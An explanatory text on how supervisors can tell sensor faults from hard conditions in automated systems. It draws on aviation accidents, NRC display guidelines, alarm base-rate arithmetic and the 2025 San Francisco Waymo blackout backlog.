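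The airspeed readings became invalid twice, first probably because ice had blocked the probes, and later because the aircraft was in a deep stall, with an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees, which the measuring system could not handle. At 02:12:02, the pilot flying said "I have no more displays", and the other pilot said they had no valid indications. On the displays, the second loss could easily have looked like the first one returning, so the crew had good reason to blame the instruments again, even though the stall was now the cause.

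The stall warning stopped because the system treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. This rule makes sense on a runway, where air may be moving past the sensor too slowly for a reliable reading. In flight, it silenced the warning when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measured speed rose above the limit and the warning started again, so the correct action appeared to cause the stall.

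The stall warning had already sounded for 54 seconds before it cut off, so the cut-off can't explain why the crew didn't respond during that time. It may have made recovery harder afterwards, particularly for the captain, who came back at almost the moment the warning stopped and found two confused colleagues, no valid speeds and no stall warning. According to the magazine Flying, the investigators recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds.

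## Displays that show the state of the system

Flight 447's lack of an angle-of-attack display is one example of a wider problem. Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned vehicles for *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* and concluded that the displays in use did not meet supervisors' needs. According to the NRC report on degraded control rooms, displays usually give operators too little information about automation's goals, current activities and performance.

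To judge whether a slow robot is coping with fog or has a fault, a supervisor needs to know what mode it is in, what it is trying to do, which inputs it has lost, how good its data are and what it will do next. Suppose the delivery robot has two laser sensors and its software uses whichever range is shorter. A display with all five items might then look like this:

| Item on the display | Fog | One laser failing undetected in clear air |
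|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Reduced speed | Reduced speed |
| Aim | Reach the next address, able to stop within the clear distance ahead | The same |
| Lost inputs | None | None |
| Data quality | Both lasers reach 6 metres | One laser reaches 6 metres, the other 40 |
| Next action | Return to walking pace when the range exceeds 15 metres | The same |

The two cases differ only in data quality, so a supervisor whose display leaves it out can't tell them apart at first. Showing the mode rules out other reasons for going slowly, such as a low battery. Showing the next action gives the supervisor a prediction to check when the fog lifts.

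### Ecological interface design

Ecological interface design represents relations between quantities as shapes, so that people can see a relation without calculating it. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out its theory in 1992. For the water tank with the drifting level sensor, a conventional display would have separate gauges for the level, the inflow and the outflow. An ecological display might show the two flows as bars and draw a line between their tops. A horizontal line means the flows are equal and the level should stay constant. The steeper the line, the faster the level should be changing.

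Engineers call the line an emergent feature because its slope depends on both flows and can't be seen in either bar alone. Other designs use the thickness or colour of a line, or the size of an icon. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, explain that these displays reduce workload because people can interpret them using patterns they already know.

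The method should be most useful in situations that nobody foresaw. Designers can write alarms only for faults they have thought of, but mass is conserved whatever has happened to the plant. If the tank leaks, the level falls while the line stays horizontal, and an operator can see the contradiction without a leak alarm.

But software draws the shapes from sensor readings, so a bad reading changes them. Without an inflow meter, the drifting level sensor tilts the line to match the false rise, and the fault doesn't show. If there is a meter, the line stays horizontal while the displayed level climbs, and the mismatch reveals the fault.

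### Experiments with failed and noisy sensors

The NRC report reviews several experiments on this weakness. Neville Moray and colleagues (1993, 1994) compared a graphic display of a nuclear plant with two sets of ordinary gauges, one set with an added plot of pressure against temperature. The graphic display combined readings from 35 sensors into a curve representing the plant's steam cycle, in which water boils, drives a turbine, condenses and returns. Undergraduates, graduate students and professional operators watched nine events from a simplified reactor simulation. Overall, the graphic display seemed to help all three groups detect and diagnose faults.

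In two of the nine events, an instrument was at fault. A steam generator's pressure reading failed and dropped to zero in one, and a level reading drifted to zero in the other. Moray and colleagues noticed that a single failed sensor distorted the curve until it had no physical meaning, even though the plant was in a normal state. With ordinary gauges, the same failure left 34 usable readings. They thought this distortion might outweigh the display's advantages.

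They did not analyse separately how people performed when a sensor failed, so this is an observation about the picture, not a measured loss of performance. A badly distorted curve also has the merit of failing obviously, as Bainbridge wanted. The sloping line on the tank display seems more dangerous to rely on because it looks right.

Reising and Sanderson (2000, 2004) tested whether people could tell a failed sensor from a failed process. They had four groups of 11 college students control a simulated pasteurizer, a plant that heats a liquid to kill germs. Two groups used an ecological display, and two used a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. For each display, one group had a full set of sensors and the other had a minimal set, with software deriving the missing values. In some trials, a sensor or a part of the process failed, and the students had to diagnose the fault.

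The students with the ecological display and full sensors did best. The other three groups each diagnosed fewer than 50% of the faults correctly. The group with the ecological display and minimal sensors scored lowest, but not significantly lower than the group with the conventional diagram and the same sensors. The experiment shows that missing sensors lower scores more with the ecological display than with the diagram, but not that the ecological display becomes the worse of the two. A company planning to replace its old gauges with graphics has reason to check its sensors first.

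Olivier St-Cyr and Kim Vicente studied noise, the random error in a reading, rather than complete failure. In each of three experiments, 20 students controlled a simulation of two streams of water feeding two heated reservoirs. One display showed the physical layout of the equipment, and the other added graphics with emergent features.

In the first experiment (2004), the noise varied randomly from trial to trial, within a range based on manufacturers' accuracy figures. As the noise grew, both groups took longer to reach a steady state and controlled the process less smoothly. In the second experiment (2005), students completed 60 trials with noise at the industrial norm, then ten trials at each of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 times the norm. Completion times rose again with the noise, and the increase was larger for students with the added graphics.

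Oddly, students with the plain layout in the second experiment controlled the process less smoothly at first, but at the two highest noise levels they were as smooth as they had been at the industrial norm. St-Cyr and Vicente suspected a change of strategy but had not collected the data to check. Practice could also explain the result, because the noise only increased, so the students were most experienced when it was worst.

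St-Cyr (2006) increased noise on selected sensors only, because noise that affects every sensor equally is unrealistic. The increase did not affect completion times or smoothness for students with the plain layout, but both got worse for students with the added graphics. These students had been controlling the process by watching the emergent features, and they had to change their approach when noise distorted those features.

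### What the student experiments can show

The NRC report is cautious about applying these results to real control rooms. Most participants were students with little training who were still working out how to run the process. Their simulated plants had a few sensors instead of hundreds, and their displays were much simpler than a control room's. The 50% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a professional crew would diagnose correctly.

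Professionals might well do better, because they know their plant and, like the crews at Halden, can check a reading with colleagues and against other instruments. But they are also used to trusting instruments, which could make them do worse, and we can't tell from the experiments which effect is larger.

The part that does carry over doesn't depend on who is watching. Expertise helps people look for evidence elsewhere, but even experts can't get information from a display that doesn't contain it.

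Graphic displays are still worth using instead of gauges, despite these problems. The NRC report cites a considerable body of research in which graphic displays helped operators, especially in unplanned and unanticipated events. People take in a shape more easily than a set of separate numbers, and the shape shows relations that are important for understanding what a plant is doing. The report therefore recommends limiting the harm from bad sensors instead of avoiding graphics.

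It also gives designers questions to answer before they install a graphic display. Can operators tell when an instrument has failed? Could they mistake the failure for a real event in the plant, or a real event for an instrument failure? Should they stop using the display once they know that an input is bad, and how easily could they switch to a backup? The risk of mistaking a real event for an instrument failure deserves particular attention, because an operator who has been misled by faulty sensors several times may dismiss an important reading that is correct.

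### The NRC's guidelines on data quality

The NRC turned this research into guidelines that its staff use to review control room designs. The guidelines form a section of the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), and the December 2025 report reprints them with the reasoning behind them. Much of the advice is about preventing a bad number from looking like a good one.

Where possible, software should check readings before displaying them. Suppose three thermometers in a hot pipe read 290, 292 and 0 °C because the third has lost power. Their average is 194 °C, which is believable but about 97 °C too low. A range check, which rejects values that a working sensor couldn't produce there, would remove the zero and raise the average to 291 °C. If the third thermometer had drifted to 270 °C instead, its reading would pass the range check, so the software also needs to compare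 the sensors with one another.

Physical laws provide a further check. The flow of coolant through a reactor should match the flow calculated from the reactor's power and the rise in coolant temperature:

expected flow = power ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

If the measured temperature rise is 10% too low, the expected flow will be about 11% too high and won't match the reading from a working flow meter.

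The display should also show the result of each check. The guidelines distinguish invalid data, which have failed a check, from unvalidated data, which the software couldn't check, perhaps because there was no second sensor. Unvalidated readings should stay on the screen with a clear label, since trained operators may still find them useful. When validation fails, operators should also be able to call up individual sensor readings to find the one causing the problem.

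Another guideline asks displays to help operators see where each value comes from. The NRC lists four sources:

- directly sensed, such as an outflow from a meter in the outlet pipe;
- derived, such as an inflow that software works out from the changing level;
- synthetic, meaning a higher-level quantity that no sensor could measure, such as the overall status of a safety function;
- entered by a user.

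On the tank display, a dashed outline around the derived inflow would remind an operator that the inflow is not independent evidence about the level. This is easy on a small display but harder in a modern control room, where much of the safety-critical information is derived, according to the NRC report. If most of the screen has dashed outlines, people will probably stop noticing them. It may be more useful to let an operator select a value and have the display highlight every sensor that contributes to it.

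Displays should also show a loss of capacity while the system still works. The guidelines call for notice of lost redundancy, overloaded equipment and slow communications, with an alarm only if someone has to act at once. A message that doesn't require an operator may go to maintenance staff instead. For the delivery robot that has lost one of its two distance sensors, the system would send a note to the workshop and show a small mark on the supervisor's screen.

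### Monitoring the monitor

A display can also fail as a whole. The NRC report describes one plant where the computer behind the overhead alarm panel locked up, leaving the control room without those alarms for more than an hour. Nobody noticed until an operator saw an alarm on an auxiliary printer and realised that the matching window on the panel had not lit. Investigators found that a particular keyboard entry could freeze the system if a switch was in the wrong position. The crew had no procedure for losing the panel, and nobody had trained them to check that it was working.

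In a chemical plant, a process disturbance overloaded the control computer, which stopped updating the screens. The operators moved valves, saw no change on the screens, and took this to mean that their actions weren't working. They kept moving the valves until they were fully open or fully closed, which made the disturbance worse and led to an emergency shutdown.

Status lights can mislead in a similar way. At the Perry nuclear plant in 2007, a power supply for the feedwater controls had deteriorated until it could no longer carry the full load alone. Its light still indicated normal operation. When a second power supply failed, the weakened one couldn't take over, the feedwater pumps stopped and the reactor shut down. The operators needed to know how much load the supply could carry, and the light didn't measure that.

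The NRC's guidelines therefore call for a visible sign that the display is working and a way to request a check without disturbing the plant. They suggest that a date and time display can show whether a computer screen is functioning. A clock is better than nothing, but it has the same weakness as the heartbeats at Azure, because it can keep running after the data have stopped arriving. For a remote supervisor, the age of each reading would be more informative. A camera picture from 40 seconds ago may look normal even if the robot has since left that street.

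The evidence for the guidelines comes largely from student experiments and accounts of past failures, and the NRC report calls for confirmatory research with professional operators. Some of the advice, such as making it obvious when an instrument is dead, hardly needs an experiment. It is less clear how many labels and status messages people can use before the extra information hinders them.

### Lion Air flight 610

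On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors. According to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), an automatic flight-control function called MCAS relied on only one of them, which gave false readings. MCAS lowers the nose when the angle of attack appears too high, so these readings made it push the aircraft towards the sea.

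A US repair company had miscalibrated the sensor before it was installed in the aircraft. The 737 MAX was supposed to show an "AOA DISAGREE" alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different values. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the alert was not correctly enabled during the aircraft's development. It therefore did not appear, just as it would not have appeared if both sensors had been good.

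The alert probably would not have saved flight 610. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes Boeing's position that the alert was not essential for flying the aircraft. The recorded speeds and altitudes also differed between the left and right instruments, so the crew already had signs of trouble. Another message might have led them to start with the wrong checklist, delaying their response to the unreliable airspeed.

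The missing alert probably mattered more on the ground. The aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same bad sensor just before the accident flight. Without the alert, that crew could not report that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, and KNKT found that this helped prevent the engineer from fixing the problem. The maintenance procedures had separate instructions for disagreements in airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, so the messages a crew reported affected where an engineer started looking.

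The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct the air pressure measurements from which they calculate airspeed and altitude. One bad angle-of-attack sensor could therefore produce disagreements in all three quantities, but the alert for angle of attack didn't work. An engineer who saw only the airspeed and altitude disagreements had good reason to start with the pressure measurements rather than the faulty sensor.

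The investigators also blamed other design flaws, training and maintenance, so the crash can't be attributed to the missing message alone. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, but the software can now keep MCAS off without identifying the faulty one. The aircraft is then in degraded operation, and the crew still needs a working alert to know why.

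### Showing what an agent is doing and why

Sensor labels are enough for a tank, but a supervisor also has to follow the decisions of an autonomous agent. Chen, Procci and colleagues use "agent transparency" for how well an interface helps a person understand an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. Their model has three levels, adapted from Endsley's account of situation awareness:

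1. What the agent is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions. The robot is travelling to the next address at reduced speed.
2. Why: its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. The laser range is 6 metres, and the robot must be able to stop within that distance.
3. What it expects to happen: predicted results, the chance of success and any uncertainty. The delivery will be about 12 minutes late if the range doesn't improve.

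Chen and colleagues suggest that a supervisor in a hurry may not need every level, only the proposed action and its expected result. That seems right for deciding whether to accept a plan. It is less helpful for telling a fault from difficult conditions, because both robots would report the same action and the same delay. The second level is more useful here because the supervisor can check the reported range of 6 metres against the camera, which may show much further down the street.

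Greater transparency should not always lead to greater trust. The aim is calibrated trust, in which people rely on an agent as much as its reliability justifies, so a clear view of a poor agent should make them trust it less. Chen and colleagues sort a supervisor's decisions as follows:

| The agent is | The supervisor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts its decision | Proper use |
| Right | Overrides it | Disuse |
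| Wrong | Accepts its decision | Misuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it and makes the right correction | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it and makes the wrong correction | Error |

Disuse corresponds to stopping a sound robot, and misuse to letting a faulty one continue. The last row is easy to forget, but a supervisor can correctly judge that the robot is faulty and still steer it into a lamp post. A display that only reveals the fault does little to prevent this.

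*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports that, in simulations from two military research projects, operators performed their tasks better as the agents became more transparent. This doesn't necessarily mean that they diagnosed faults better. More information also takes time to read, and Chen and colleagues expect it to increase workload unless designers combine it into a simple picture.

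An accurate account of an agent's reasoning can still mislead if the data behind it are false, as with the failing laser. The display should show the agent's reasons next to evidence from other sources, such as the camera picture or the other laser's range reading. The problem is greater with language-model agents, which can write fluent explanations of almost anything.

### Commands and results

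A display can show what a system is meant to be doing by including its controller's command. If a robot is moving at 1 km/h and its software is commanding 1 km/h, the low speed is intended. If the software is commanding 5 km/h, the robot is failing to reach the commanded speed, which suggests a jammed wheel or a steep kerb. A display of only the actual speed would look the same in both cases.

Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, tested whether people supervise better when they have access to the command. Their reasoning starts from a simple controller that pushes harder the further it is from its target. If *r* is the target, *y* the current position and *K* the strength of the response, the command *u* is roughly:

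u = K × (r − y), and therefore r = y + u/K

A person who knows the command as well as the system's position can work out where the system is heading, rather than having to guess the target from where it has already gone. In a computer simulation with a realistic delay, adding the command reduced the average error in estimating the target by about 30%, from 0.66 to 0.46.

Ten people then watched a cursor follow one of three moving targets and pressed a key to show which one. A hidden human operator, standing in for the automation, moved the cursor with a joystick. The participants either had no access to the operator's joystick movements, watched a second joystick copy them, or rested a hand on that second joystick and felt it move.

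| Access to the command | Time with the correct target selected | Delay in selecting it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
| Seeing the joystick | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| Feeling the joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

Accuracy differed significantly only between feeling the joystick and seeing it. Feeling it was not significantly better than having no access to it. The operator also happened to track the targets less accurately when participants could see or feel the joystick, which made the participants' task harder and may have hidden some of the benefit.

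With ten participants and small differences, the experiment is weak evidence for vibrating joysticks. Its more useful result may be that people who could see the command were no more accurate than people who saw only the cursor, although in theory they had better information. Some of them said they ignored the joystick or found it distracting. A designer who adds the commanded speed to the robot's display should put it beside the actual speed, so that people can compare the two at a glance.

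### Displaying uncertainty

An uncertainty display shows how far a system's estimate may be from the truth. For example, it might show a distance as 6 metres with a band from 4 to 9, instead of just 6 metres. Chen and colleagues include this information in their third level, and the NRC's guidelines allow a numerical estimate as a label for data quality. Showing uncertainty should help people rely on an estimate when it is good and look for other evidence when it isn't.

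A supervisor can't tell from a single confidence band whether a robot has a fault. Fog makes laser readings more scattered, and a failing sensor can do the same, so the band may widen equally in both cases. Showing a separate band for each laser helps more, because the supervisor can compare them.

Engineers also need to check that the bands are accurate. If a robot reports 200 distances, each with a band that should contain the true distance 90% of the time, about 180 of the bands should contain it. If only 120 do, the bands are too narrow and can lead people to trust the robot too much. Engineers can test this on streets where they know the distances, but bands that are accurate in clear weather may be too narrow in fog.

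Consistent errors are harder to show. Suppose a miscalibrated laser makes every obstacle appear 2 metres too far away, and its readings vary by only a centimetre. Software that estimates uncertainty from this variation will draw a narrow band around the wrong distance. Averaging 100 independent readings makes the band ten times narrower but doesn't reduce the 2-metre error. The robot could then hit an obstacle while the display showed almost no uncertainty. A second laser would expose the error, and the display could then widen the band to include both readings or mark the distance as invalid.

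## Deciding whether to intervene before the cause is known

Good displays shorten a supervisor's doubt about the cause but don't always end it. The delivery robot may be twenty seconds from a road crossing while its laser readings still fit both fog and a failing sensor. Some standard responses work whatever the cause, such as lowering the nose when an aircraft is close to a stall. When no such response exists, the supervisor has to consider how likely a fault is and how much harm would come from intervening needlessly or from failing to intervene when needed.

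### The intervention threshold

Let *p* be the probability of a fault, L1 the loss from a needless intervention and L2 the loss from an unaddressed fault. A supervisor who intervenes loses L1 if the robot turns out to be sound, which averages (1 − p) × L1. A supervisor who leaves the robot alone loses L2 if it turns out to be faulty, which averages p × L2. Intervening is better when

(1 − p) × L1 < p × L2, or equivalently p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

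Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm, through a late parcel and a van trip. An unaddressed fault does 19 units on average, because most faulty robots hit nothing and a few hit someone. The threshold for stopping the robot is then a 1/20, or 5%, chance of a fault. A supervisor who puts the chance at 10% should stop the robot, even though it is probably fine.

L2 includes only the extra loss from leaving the fault alone. It excludes the loss from fetching the faulty robot, because someone has to fetch it sooner or later.

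At the rule's threshold, 19 out of 20 interventions are needless. A manager who judges supervisors by their needless stops will push them to wait for stronger evidence, which raises the threshold even though no one has decided that collisions matter less.

### Uncertain losses and risky interventions

In practice, nobody knows that the loss is 19. If it is 9, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99, the threshold is 1%. A supervisor who puts the chance of a fault at 40% should stop the robot on any of these figures, and one who puts it at 0.1% should leave it alone. Better estimates of the losses would help only when the supervisor puts the chance between 1% and 10%. An organisation can work out such a range in advance, but nobody can do it in twenty seconds.

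A more serious problem is that intervening can itself be dangerous. In some of the accidents that Sheridan and Nadler reviewed, people switched off the automation and then handled the manual recovery badly. If intervening adds an expected loss *d*, whether or not there is a fault, the threshold becomes (L1 + d) / (L1 + L2). For example, if steering the robot by blurred video has a *d* of 3, the threshold for taking the controls is 4/20, or 20%. No probability of a fault justifies taking over if *d* is larger than L2.

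Interventions can also fail. If a stop command reaches a faulty robot only half the time, it prevents only half of L2 on average, and the threshold rises from 5% to 1 / (1 + 9.5), or about 9.5%.

Each possible intervention therefore has its own threshold. A brief, needless pause that the supervisor can undo might cause a loss of only 0.1, so pausing is justified once the chance of a fault exceeds about 0.5%. Pausing also gives the supervisor time to check. At a 10% chance of a fault, stopping the robot for good causes an average loss of 0.9, and leaving it alone causes an average loss of 1.9. A check that settles the question and loses 0.2 through delay is better than either, as long as the robot can do no harm in the meantime. But the loss from a pause is small only if the robot stops in a harmless place and few other machines are pausing at the same time.

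### What an alarm adds

Applying the rule requires a probability that people tend to overestimate when an alarm goes off. Suppose 1 robot in 1,000 has a sensor fault when checked. The alarm detects 95% of faults and goes off falsely in 2% of checks on fault-free robots. The table shows the results of 100,000 checks. In the last row, all the checks take place in fog, which I assume sets off both alarms in half of the checks on fault-free robots.

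| What sounds | Faulty robots (100) | Sound robots (99,900) | Chance that the robot is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Two independent alarms | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Two alarms in fog | 90 | 49,950 | 0.2% |

After one alarm, the chance of a fault is about 4.5%. Sound robots far outnumber faulty ones, so even a 2% error rate produces 21 false alarms for every real one. If the loss is 1 for intervening on a sound robot and 19 for leaving a faulty one running, the threshold for intervening is 5%. The chance of a fault is just under that, so the supervisor should let the robot continue, or pause it and look.

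If a second alarm with the same error rates also goes off, the chance of a fault rises to about 69%, and the supervisor should clearly intervene. The second alarm adds this much evidence only because it is independent of the first. When a robot has no fault, each alarm goes off 2% of the time, so two independent alarms both go off only 0.04% of the time.

In fog, the two alarms are no longer independent. Fog shortens the laser's range and blurs the camera picture, so both alarms may sound with nothing broken. A supervisor who applies the clear-weather figure will put the probability of a fault at 69%, when it is actually about 0.2%. Even if damp made faults ten times as common, the probability would be under 2%, still below the threshold.

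Even occasional fog can make a double alarm weak evidence of a fault. If one check in twenty takes place in fog and the rest in clear air, only about 3.4% of double alarms come from faulty robots. Engineers who tested the alarms on dry days would expect 69%. Adding more alarms of the same kind won't help, because fog will trigger them too. The supervisor needs evidence that fog affects differently, such as a comparison between the robot's two lasers.

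### How people respond to alarms

Supervisors learn how much to trust an alarm from experience rather than calculation, and what they learn depends on how the alarm tends to fail. Psychologists distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (trusting that all is well when it stays silent). Frequent false alarms should reduce compliance, and frequent misses should reduce reliance, leading people to watch the raw data more.

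Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an automatic alarm. Misses mainly affected reliance, as expected. False alarms affected both compliance and reliance, making the students less ready to act on the alarm and less trusting of its silence. Overall, an alarm prone to false alarms hurt their performance more than one prone to misses.

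In a 2007 review of 20 studies, Wickens and Dixon estimated that a diagnostic aid less than about 70% reliable leaves people worse off than no aid. That figure is hard to apply to rare faults. The alarm in the table is right in 98% of checks, yet nearly all its warnings are false. Faults in experiments also have to be common enough for students to encounter several in an hour, while someone supervising a robot may wait weeks for one.

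Ignoring a warning can be correct rather than complacent. When the probability of a fault is 4.5% and the losses are 1 and 19, the robot should continue under the rule. But the habit of ignoring the warning carries over to situations with other losses. If the same alarm sounds outside a school, where an unaddressed fault would cause a loss of 99, the threshold is 1%, and the supervisor who has learned to dismiss the alarm should act on it.

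Designers can make an alarm stricter, at the price of more misses. Suppose a stricter version detects only 80% of faults but has a false alarm rate of 0.2%. A single warning then means a 29% chance of a fault. Over 100,000 checks, the losses compare like this:

- Ignoring the original alarm: 100 unaddressed faults × 19 = 1,900.
- Acting on every original alarm: 1,998 needless stops + 5 missed faults × 19 = 2,093.
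- Acting on every stricter alarm: 200 needless stops + 20 missed faults × 19 = 580.

The stricter alarm misses four times as many faults but cuts the losses by more than two-thirds, because its warnings are worth acting on. If L2 were much larger, the extra misses would matter more and the more sensitive alarm could be better.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its robotaxis were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

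Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. In some cases, the car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but the outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog.

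According to Waymo's timeline, the first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume, answers took longer, and some cars stayed where they were. Fortune (2025) described videos of cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, a few in the middle of an intersection, as other drivers swerved around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

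*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, compared with six on the Saturday before. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. Stopped cars held up public transit in seven incidents, once for 41 minutes.

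Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city thinks its list of robotaxi incidents leaves out many, because staff handling an emergency have more urgent work than writing reports.

The two accounts differ slightly on when the trouble started. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic, well before the spike at 5 p.m. One car doesn't disprove Waymo's timeline, but the city's emergency director also told a later hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately.

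### How many cars stopped

Later coverage usually reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more and about 60 cars that people had to move by hand. GSMinfo, summarising a Fast Company investigation, attributes both figures to a public hearing. City officials at that hearing, on 2 March 2026, were citing Waymo's data, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

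The figures come from Waymo's filing of 30 January, which lists 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds, a count Waymo had at first claimed was confidential. Waymo says that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself and that people retrieved the rest. From this the city inferred up to 64 retrievals, which is 4% of 1,593. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says there were at least 63, but in its summary it also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That confuses stops with cars, since only 829 cars were in the area and some stopped more than once.

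Even the correct figure is a poor measure of the harm. According to Waymo, the 1,593 stops include cars stuck in ordinary congestion or waiting behind another vehicle, and some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. But a 40-minute stop counts the same as a two-minute one. Waymo hasn't released the durations, which would be a better measure.

### Sound cars in an inadequate system

The outage was a degraded condition, and treating dark signals as four-way stops was degraded operation. The cars slowed somewhat but kept going, as their designers intended. The designers also had the cars ask for confirmation, which was reasonable for a single car at a single junction.

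The design insufficiency was in how the cars and the assistants worked together. The cars could send far more requests than the assistants could answer, and a car waiting for an answer stayed in the road. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests a malfunction, though outsiders can't check this. An assistant who looked at one waiting car would have seen it working as it should, because the problem was visible only in the number of requests arriving from the whole city.

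A Waymo car stops and requests confirmation when its software is not sure enough that going is safe, so the request is itself a decision under doubt. Waymo doesn't publish the level of doubt it uses, but says it set up these checks in its early deployment out of caution, and that they worked in smaller outages. A needless stop did little harm then. With hundreds of cars in a blackout, the same stop might hold up a bus or an ambulance. If the loss from a needless stop (L1) rises from 1 to 6 and the loss from going when it's unsafe (L2) stays at 19, the threshold for stopping moves from a 5% to a 24% chance of danger. A car that still stops at 5% is then too cautious for the city as a whole.

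The requests also shared a cause, as the two alarms in fog did. Assistants who answer them one at a time solve the same problem repeatedly, when a single judgement about the power cut could cover hundreds of cars.

### When requests outpace the assistants

Invented figures can show how quickly such a backlog grows. Suppose 20 assistants each clear one request a minute, and a power cut raises requests from cars to 40 a minute. The queue then grows by 20 cars a minute. After 5 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 5 minutes. After 30 minutes, 600 are waiting, and the last will wait 30 minutes.

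The queue remains after the surge ends. If requests then fall to 10 a minute, the assistants reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute and need an hour to clear it. A similar backlog may explain why most of San Francisco's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, although the cars also had to return through the same gridlock.

The order in which the assistants answer requests also matters. If they take requests in the order they arrive, a car that blocks an ambulance at minute 30 gets its answer at minute 60, after 600 cars that may be blocking nobody. In the blog post *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Smith suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause spiralling delays, worse than the staff shortage alone would explain. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might first require moving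 another. He was speculating, before Waymo had explained the backlog.

Hiring more assistants to handle the queue is expensive. In the example, the company would need 40 assistants just to stop the queue from growing, and half of them would have little to do on any other day. If the cars could skip half of their requests, the original 20 would be enough. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. At the hearing, the company declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars.

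### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo mostly chose to reduce the requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need not send a request about each dark signal. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert, so that staff can respond sooner. The alert seems to me the more valuable change because, in the example above, the surge is obvious from the request rate in the first minute or two, long before anyone has waited half an hour. Waymo also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and now sorts operational problems by priority.

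In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure". He considers it normal for a car to stop when uncertain, but a problem for thousands to stop at once. In a Reuters story carried by Cyprus Mail, he said regulators should now demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

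Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the US road safety regulator, focused on the people involved. She said in the same story that remote operations exist for the moments when the system doesn't respond as it should, so the federal government should regulate them and make sure there is a backup for catastrophic failures. Both wanted extra permit requirements once a fleet grows beyond a certain size.

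Koopman's earthquake scenario is a harder test than 20 December, when the assistants could still reach the cars, but too slowly. If an earthquake took down the mobile network, neither a second shift of assistants nor a message about a blacked-out region could reach the cars, and they would have to find a safe place to stop by themselves. Smith has argued for years that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, hasn't reached a minimal risk condition (a safe stopped state) and arguably shouldn't count as highly automated.

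Waymo's most specific change also covers only one kind of emergency. In November 2026, Waymo again paused its service in San Francisco after a storm flooded streets and several robotaxis couldn't get through, causing traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### A fleet that stopped by itself

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, though there was no blackout. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and said more than 100 cars were affected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger saw an on-screen message that reported a malfunction and said staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The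 Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that others spent nearly two hours in their cars.

Whether other traffic was moving helped indicate the cause. Human drivers in San Francisco were stuck too, which pointed to conditions that everyone shared. The cause in Wuhan seemed to be inside the fleet, because only one company's cars had stopped.

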